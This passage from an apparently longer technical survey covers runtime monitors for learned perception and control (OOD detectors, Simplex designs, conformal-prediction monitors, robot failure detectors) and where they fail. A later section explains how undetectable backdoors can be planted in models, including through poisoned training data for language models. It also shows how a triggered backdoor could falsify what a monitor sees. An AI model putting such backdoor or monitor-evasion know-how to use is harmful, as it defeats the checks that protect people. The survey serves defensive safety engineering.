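3. During operation, it measures the same properties in each new image, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme.

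The last monitor examines the network's activations. Before deployment, it collects the activations behind the network's correct detections and sorts them into groups. It then defines a box around each group by recording the lowest and highest value of each activation. Suppose each detection has two activations, which in one group range from 2 to 5 and from 0.1 to 0.4. A new detection with activations of 3 and 0.9 lies outside that box because 0.9 is above 0.4. The monitor rejects a detection that lies outside every box.

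Output monitors often use the network's own confidence score, although networks can be very confident when they are wrong. Others measure how much several separately trained networks disagree, or check whether successive outputs are plausible. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections is travelling at 20 m/s and its network reports a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. A tenth of a second later, the obstacle should be 48 m away, and a plausibility monitor raises an alarm if it has vanished from the network's output. If the network never detects the obstacle at all, its outputs are consistent and this monitor raises no alarm.

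### Hazards removed and availability lost

A good detector of unfamiliar images does not necessarily make a plant safer, because networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues therefore score monitors by their effect on the whole system, with three measures from earlier work:

- Safety gain is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the result.
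- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the result.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the result.

Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 100 images, including 40 of the wrong ones. Its safety gain is 4%, the residual hazard is 16% and the availability cost is 6%. Rejecting 100 images at random would catch 20 errors on average, half as many as this monitor catches.

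*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses more general metrics. Each image gets a safety score of 0 if the monitor misses an error and 1 otherwise, and a mission score of 0 if the monitor rejects a correct result and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is the rise in the average safety score when engineers add the monitor, residual hazard is how far that average remains below 1, and availability cost is the fall in the average mission score. Engineers can choose to count only dangerous errors, such as missing a stopped car in the vehicle's path.

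Salvi and colleagues compared their own rule-based monitor with three standard classifiers and a random one on images from real driving. When they counted only dangerous errors, a neural-network monitor left the smallest residual hazard, 0.09%, but it rejected correct results on 77% of images. Their own monitor rejected correct results on 3% of images, but its safety gain was zero and its residual hazard was the highest of the five, at 0.5%. They nevertheless claim in the abstract that their monitor increases safety more than existing monitors do. The figures may also be unreliable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the monitored network's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the reported totals differ.

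### Three monitors on landing images

Dario and colleagues trained a small object-detection network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column below follows from the published figures:

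| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, but monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The three together rejected 41% of all images and achieved a safety gain of 9.7%, while rejecting 41% at random would have given 8.2%. Only the activation monitor was clearly better than chance. Adding the other two to it hardly improved results on the accepted images but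 raised the share of rejected images from 11% to 41%. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

They then corrupted the test images with glare, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The input monitor rejected nearly every image with even the weakest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the network's errors, slightly more than random rejection at the same rate would have. The activation monitor missed 94% of the errors under the strongest noise, possibly because it examines the activations behind each detection and so may have nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

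### Bounding a perception network's error

None of these three monitors comes with a proof that it will catch dangerous errors. *GUARDIAN*, the filter that accepts only commands that are safe in every possible state, has a proof for attacks of limited size. The attacker may change each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by at most ε. In each cycle, the filter works as follows:

1. A verification tool calculates how far the network's output could move if every input value were up to ε higher or lower. For example, if one step computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 1.1 and b between 0.5 and 0.6, the result lies between 1.4 and 1.7.
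2. The filter widens this range by the network's largest error on unattacked inputs, which engineers must establish beforehand. The result is a box that contains the plant's true state.
3. The filter checks where the controller's command could lead from every state in the box. It uses a function V(x), computed before deployment, which is zero or positive in the recoverable set and negative outside it.
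4. If V could become negative, the filter sends the command that makes the lowest possible V as high as it can.

In the main test, run in a flight simulator, a network estimated a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. With an ε of 0.021, an attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filter kept it on. Each cycle took about 0.03 s of the 0.1 s available.

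At one point, the box of possible states extended past the edge of the runway, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. This kept all 100,000 sampled trajectories on the runway because the turn moved every state in the box in a safe direction. The proof requires that, near the boundary of the recoverable set, one direction of command helps in every state in the box. The filter must check during operation that the box is small enough for this to hold.

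In another simulation, a moving object located itself by its distances from four landmarks. An ordinary safety filter did not keep the object safe under attack, but *GUARDIAN* did in all 20 runs for each of two landmark layouts. It was more conservative where the landmarks' positions made the estimate more vulnerable. In a test with one state variable, *GUARDIAN* was less restrictive than two barrier-function filters that allow for estimation errors, and it kept the system safe where a third did not.

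The guarantee holds only if ε is correct. A false object on the runway can change pixels by much more than 0.021, and the box may then not contain the true state. The computation needed for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The proof covers only plants with a single command variable, although engineers can split some plants into several single-command plants. All the tests were simulations.

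### Cross-checking with a simple obstacle detector

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied the Simplex idea to perception. A learned network drives the vehicle, while a classical algorithm groups lidar points into objects. From the lidar's geometry, engineers can prove that this algorithm detects every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 m. If the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² without delay, it must stay below √(2 × 5 × 30) = 17.3 m/s to be sure of stopping in time.

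A monitor compares the two sets of detections. If the network has missed an obstacle that threatens a collision, the monitor brakes the vehicle to a stop. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle is present but not its type. It applies to obstacles that are tall enough and either stationary or moving away. It does not cover pedestrians crossing the road, oncoming cars, low objects such as a plank, or false lidar readings.

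This monitor does not use lane information, so it may also stop for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets it use the lane boundaries that the learned network detects. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything beyond that lane.

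Designers normally keep learned outputs out of a safety monitor. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for learned lane detection. They prove that the monitor still protects against missed obstacles if lane detection is correct and neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. They prohibit the monitor from using anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a fault in a shared dependency could disable both the monitor and the detector.

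The risk rises if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of failure is f₁ in the original design and

f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

in the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but this depends on the values. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%.

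Such double faults may also be more common than the word "independent" suggests. In their implementation, a single network produced both the lane and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar. The detections are independent by their definition because neither feeds into the other, but a fault in the shared layers or sensors could corrupt both.

To test the designs in a driving simulator, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each case ten times:

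| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Both monitored designs stopped in front of the obstacle in their own lane, which ended the run. In a separate test in another simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle's location to a route planner, and the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs by driving around it. The main tests had stationary obstacles, clear weather and no other traffic. They also assumed correct lane detection, so they do not measure the risk from double faults.

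### Predicting a safety violation

A monitor can also track the plant's motion without examining the network. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) prefer this approach in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* because unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many cases, an out-of-distribution detector would have raised a false alarm, because the motion became very unlike the training data but the system remained well within its safety limits.

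Their monitor relies on conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from past prediction errors. Suppose a monitor has predicted a vehicle's clearance from obstacles 100 times, and in 90 cases it overestimated by no more than 0.2 m. It can then subtract 0.2 m from its next prediction and expect the true clearance to be at least that large about 90% of the time. This works only if the new situation resembles the old ones. Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that drops this condition:

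1. A learned model predicts the next five states of the plant from the last five.
2. The monitor computes the predicted safety margin ρ̂, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required distance.
3. Once those five steps have passed, it computes the true margin ρ and stores the error ρ̂ − ρ.
4. It chooses C so that a share 1 − δₜ of the stored errors are no larger than C.
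5. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is less than C.
6. It updates δₜ to δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ), where δ is the target share of misses. The term eₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than C, which counts as a miss, and 0 otherwise.

Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the margin wider, and every other step raises it by 0.0005. Nine correct steps therefore balance one miss. Once δₜ reaches zero or less, the margin has to be wide enough to cover any error, so δₜ can never fall below −γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses is at most

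δ + (δ + γ)/(γT)

which is 10% + 21/T with these values. The limit is 20.5% for 200 steps and 11% for 2,100 steps.

This guarantee holds for any inputs, however unfamiliar, but it is an average over time, so all the misses could occur in the moments before a collision. If the monitor raises no alarm in 200 steps, the guarantee is that the safety requirement holds with an average probability of at least 79.5% per step, which is far weaker than a guarantee of no collision.

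The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars with learned controllers. One was an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale race car, in a corridor 1.5 m wide. Its lidar had either five of its 21 rays missing or noise added. The other was a race car on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, although its controller had trained with only one. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and warning is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, with a maximum of five.

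| Error margin | Missing lidar rays: recall / precision / warning | Noisy lidar: recall / precision / warning | More vehicles: recall / precision / warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 100% / 2.9 | 79% / 97% / 4.0 | 82% / 71% / 4.2 |
| Fixed | 56% / 85% / 3.1 | 90% / 79% / 4.5 | 90% / 67% / 4.5 |
| Adaptive | 56% / 92% / 3.1 | 96% / 61% / 4.8 | 97% / 54% / 4.9 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% / 76% / 4.8 | 98% / 79% / 4.9 | 98% / 59% / 4.9 |

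To retrain, the monitor saves the motions it predicted badly, groups them and trains an additional model on each group. It then selects the model that best fits the current motion. When lidar rays were missing, all of the improvement in recall over the fixed margin came from this retraining. When a fault first occurs, the monitor has no data from it to retrain on, so the relevant recall is 56%. Even after retraining, about four in ten alarms on the busy track were false.

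The lidar faults affected only the controller, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. Their results therefore apply to mistakes by a learned controller, but not to perception errors or false sensor readings that also reach the monitor.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Researchers are also building monitors for vision-language-action models, the robot controllers in Bolla's experiments. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's activations to predict whether the robot will fail its task. The researchers train the detector on activations from runs across many tasks, each labeled as a success or a failure. During a new run, the detector continually updates a failure score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

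A fixed threshold could cause false alarms because the score may rise at certain stages of a task even in successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore uses conformal prediction to compute a threshold that changes over time, based on successful runs that were not used to train its detector. If 95% of successful runs stay below such a threshold throughout, about 5% of future successful runs should trigger a false alarm, provided they resemble the earlier ones. This false-alarm rate does not indicate how many failures the detector will catch. The runs used to compute the threshold also come from tasks the detector has seen, so the false-alarm rate may differ on new tasks.

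*SAFECAST* (2026) notes that these robot controllers remain sensitive to differences between training and deployment. To make its detector more robust, it uses deliberately altered examples in training and calibration.

The models often plan several movements at once and carry out some of them before processing new images. If a robot performs ten planned movements at 20 per second, a detector that updates its score only when the model plans again can be half a second late. The detectors also predict task failure rather than safety violations. A robot can knock over a glass while successfully putting a plate away, and a detector trained only on task success has not been trained to flag the accident.

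## Faults that runtime monitors of learned components miss

Many monitors for learned components treat unfamiliar inputs as a sign of danger. But networks make errors on some familiar inputs and handle some unfamiliar ones correctly, so even a monitor that judged familiarity perfectly would miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

### Familiar but misread, strange but safe

Dario and colleagues use the term in-distribution error for a wrong output on an input that resembles the training data. Generalisation is a correct output on an input unlike the training data. Their runway detector produced both. The input monitor accepted about four fifths of the uncorrupted images that the detector misread. Adding a check on operating conditions helped only slightly: the network was wrong on 19.5% of the images that passed both checks, compared with 20.2% of all images. In heavy simulated fog,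 the network read 71% of the images correctly, but the input monitor rejected 94% of those.

The cart-and-pole test by Lin and colleagues shows the same mismatch for a controller, because unfamiliar motion often remained safe. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre for 20 steps. On average, the controller coped with changes in the pole's mass but did worse as gravity increased.

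Attackers can also cause in-distribution errors on purpose, by changing an image so slightly that it still looks ordinary.

### What familiar data cannot teach

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually learns only from familiar ones, because nobody can collect examples of everything it might encounter. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 paper on when such learning is possible. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as its training data grow, at a single guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

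Detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable without assumptions about that data, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar data in the same way. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose that 10% of a vehicle's training images show fog. If the unfamiliar images it meets later never show fog, the detector should accept foggy images. But if half of all later images are unfamiliar and all of those show fog, accepting foggy images causes errors on 50% of images, while rejecting them causes errors on only 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help the algorithm decide whether to accept foggy images.

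Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in standard supervised learning. That guarantee fails here if some detector in the class accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar and, for every input, at least one detector in the class rejects it.

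Two kinds of assumption restore learnability. One is that there are finitely many possible inputs, and that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If there is only one familiar category, the class of detectors must then contain nearly every possible rule. No real network can meet this requirement, because even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

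The other, more practical assumption limits the familiar data to a finite number of distributions. For each one, a single detector must be close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that may accompany it. The excess error then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n with n training examples, so reducing it tenfold takes roughly 100 times as much data. According to Fang and colleagues, detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but an image of a familiar road with an overturned lorry on it may not differ that clearly.

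Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They show that several become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but engineers still have no single sample size that is enough for every case. The impossibility results rule out a detector with a guarantee against everything, but they leave room for detectors of particular problems, such as snow or a dirty lens.

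### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The supplier of a network can build errors into it deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's output by slightly changing its input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient observer, meaning one whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem:

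| What the observer has | Type of model | What the observer cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to any queries | Any classifier | Find one input on which the original and altered models differ | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| All weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Distinguish the altered model from a clean one | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
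| All weights and training data | Random network with one hidden layer | Distinguish the altered model from a clean one | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

In the version with signatures, the altered model checks small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, for a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger it. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger it cannot make a new one.

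The other two versions withstand full inspection. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so an audit of the training code and data would find nothing wrong. For random Fourier features, a simple model that passes its input through randomly chosen waves, the attacker hides a faint pattern in these numbers along a secret direction. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that is hard if certain long-studied problems about lattices are hard.

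These proofs for full inspection cover simple models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training algorithms allow the same attack. The proofs are also about inspecting the model, so they do not show that a runtime monitor must miss a triggered input. But to catch one, the monitor would have to recognise a trigger it has never seen, in an input that differs only slightly from a normal one.

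An attacker who can only contaminate the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a trigger detector the same way. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

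The result does not cover a supplier who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may not exist until after the first attack.

### Removing the effect without finding the cause

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

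One method avoids running the network on the suspect input. Suppose engineers know that the correct output is a linear function of a single input, and that the network is right on most inputs. An attacker has corrupted the output for an input of 7. The defender runs the network on two random inputs, say 2 and 4, and gets 7 and 13. The line through these points gives 22 at an input of 7. The defender repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted outputs do not matter.

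The basic method can increase the network's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth when the noise in the true labels is benign, and extend the approach to polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender needs no access to the network's weights, but the methods rely on assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every possible relationship. Nobody has shown that the relationship between pixels and obstacles has a suitable structure.

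A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, runs the network on several noisy copies of the input and combines the answers. It can protect against small accidental weaknesses, but an attacker who controls the network can corrupt its answers for every input near the chosen one.

An external limit on actions provides a guarantee that holds for any controller, whatever the network learned. The proof in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* holds even if the controller has access to the plant's true state and the certified set of commands, coordinates its commands over time, and is replaced during a run. The proof therefore covers a backdoor that activates at the worst moment, provided that the backdoor cannot alter the monitor's readings.

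### False alarms and test hours

Even a low error rate produces frequent errors when a monitor makes many decisions. At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour. If dangerous perception errors occur once in 1,000 hours, this monitor raises 36,000 false alarms for each real error, even if it catches every one. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it can wrongly reject at most one frame in 36 million.

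Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts. Requiring three delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 4 m. If errors in successive frames were independent, runs of three false alarms would begin only about once in 28,000 hours. But successive frames look alike, so whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next two. False alarms therefore cluster into fewer episodes, but runs of three are far more frequent than the calculation suggests.

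Proving that failures are rare is harder still. If they occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

About 3 billion hours of operation without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. At that limit, the chance of running that long without a failure is 5%. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network generally means starting again.

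The calculation also assumes that test conditions match operating conditions and that nobody chooses when failures happen. Three billion hours without a failure would provide no evidence against a backdoor that its owner had not yet used.

Testing a controller and its monitor separately can reduce the test hours needed, but only if their failures are independent, which is hard to justify when both components are learned. If each fails in one hour out of about 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each component would then need only about 95,000 failure-free test hours.

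### Error margins in a feedback loop

The standard guarantee for conformal prediction's error margins requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Lin and colleagues point out that successive measurements of a moving system violate this condition, because each depends on the one before. A controller that reacts to the margin adds another problem, because its reaction changes the errors.

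Suppose a vehicle's distance estimate lags by a delay distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 s. When the vehicle approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, it overestimates the distance by 0 to 1 m, so a margin of 0.9 m covers 90% of cases. Engineers calibrate the monitor at this speed. The controller then relies on the 0.9 m margin and drives at 20 m/s, where the errors range from 0 to 2 m. The margin now covers only 45% of cases, although neither the sensor nor the road has changed.

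Recalibrating at 20 m/s gives a margin of 1.8 m. If the controller responds by slowing to 10 m/s, this margin is twice as large as necessary, and recalibrating again would bring back the original problem. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating for the highest speed the vehicle can reach, or by calculating a separate margin for each speed. Both remedies require them to know that the error depends on speed.

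Robust versions of conformal prediction tolerate a limited change in the data, but engineers must justify a limit on how much the controller can change the data. The adaptive version needs no such limit, but its guarantee holds only on average over the long run.

### When the model and its monitor are wrong together

A learned monitor can share errors with the network it checks because both were trained on similar data, receive the same image or have a similar design. A monitor that reads the network's activations also cannot distinguish two inputs, such as a white lorry and a bright sky, if the network's early layers turn them into the same numbers.

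Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often different object detectors fail together. They collected 2,000 images per camera in a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections as errors. The last column below is a rough estimate derived from their figures, which average the error share over images:

| Detectors | All wrong | All wrong if errors were independent |
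|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% | – |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | about 3.5% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | about 3% |
| Five different models | 4.4% | about 0.02% |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which have related designs, were wrong together about four times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. YOLOv11n also made about three quarters of YOLOv8n's errors. Pairing YOLOv8n with a detector of a different design roughly halved the joint errors. But even five different models were all wrong together more than 200 times as often as they would have been with independent errors.

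The simulator labels every object automatically, so some of these shared errors probably come from objects that were too distant or hidden for any detector to find. A monitor would still miss them. Giving one model five cameras, placed up to 0.6 m from the centre, helped less than using five models. The single model was wrong in all five views on 9.7% of objects.

Adding detectors also increases disagreement. At least one of the five models was wrong on 37.2% of objects, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would flag about a third of objects.

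Language models, which some robots use for planning, also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of them and finds that they often give the same wrong answer. On one benchmark, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a more accurate monitor may be less independent of the model it checks. Both studies compare models doing the same task, so they give only indirect evidence about a monitor trained to find another model's errors.

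### Narrower conditions, other sensors and bounded consequences

One response to these problems is to restrict where the system operates. A vehicle that drives only on one fenced route in daylight meets fewer unfamiliar inputs, and engineers can test a larger share of its possible situations. The restriction helps only if the engineers can state the conditions and the monitor can check them. Dario and colleagues found that 64% of the training images in a public runway-detection dataset met their definition of the operating conditions. The definition required clear weather, but the images came with data only on time, place and the aircraft's position and attitude, so their monitor could not have rejected an image for being foggy.

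Checking with a different kind of sensor reduces the shared errors more directly. A lidar does not depend on the colours that can confuse a camera-based neural network, and a geometric algorithm for grouping lidar points does not use the network's training data. The two can still fail together, for instance in thick fog, which scatters both daylight and laser pulses. Simple algorithms also recognise less. For example, the lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* could miss a plank on the road.

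A third reply is to predict what the next action will do rather than try to recognise faults. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector of visible signs of failure with a learned predictor of an action's consequences, and raises an alarm if either one indicates a failure. On a real robot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed cases and on successful ones) was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best of six other methods scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.80. The improvement is small, and even at a balanced accuracy of 0.90 the error rate is far too high by the earlier arithmetic.

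*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that predictive monitors depend on learned dynamics. If a robot has never encountered a wet plate, its model may predict a firm grip when the plate will slip. A limit derived from physics, such as the stopping distance, avoids this dependence because engineers can check the formula and measure the braking force. It also reduces false alarms, because a strange image doesn't trigger an intervention while the vehicle has room to stop.

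A monitor that enforces a physical limit still needs accurate information about the system's state, which a backdoor in a perception network can falsify. If the backdoor's trigger removes an obstacle from the network's output and the monitor uses that output, the monitor will calculate the stopping distance correctly and still allow the vehicle to accelerate toward it.
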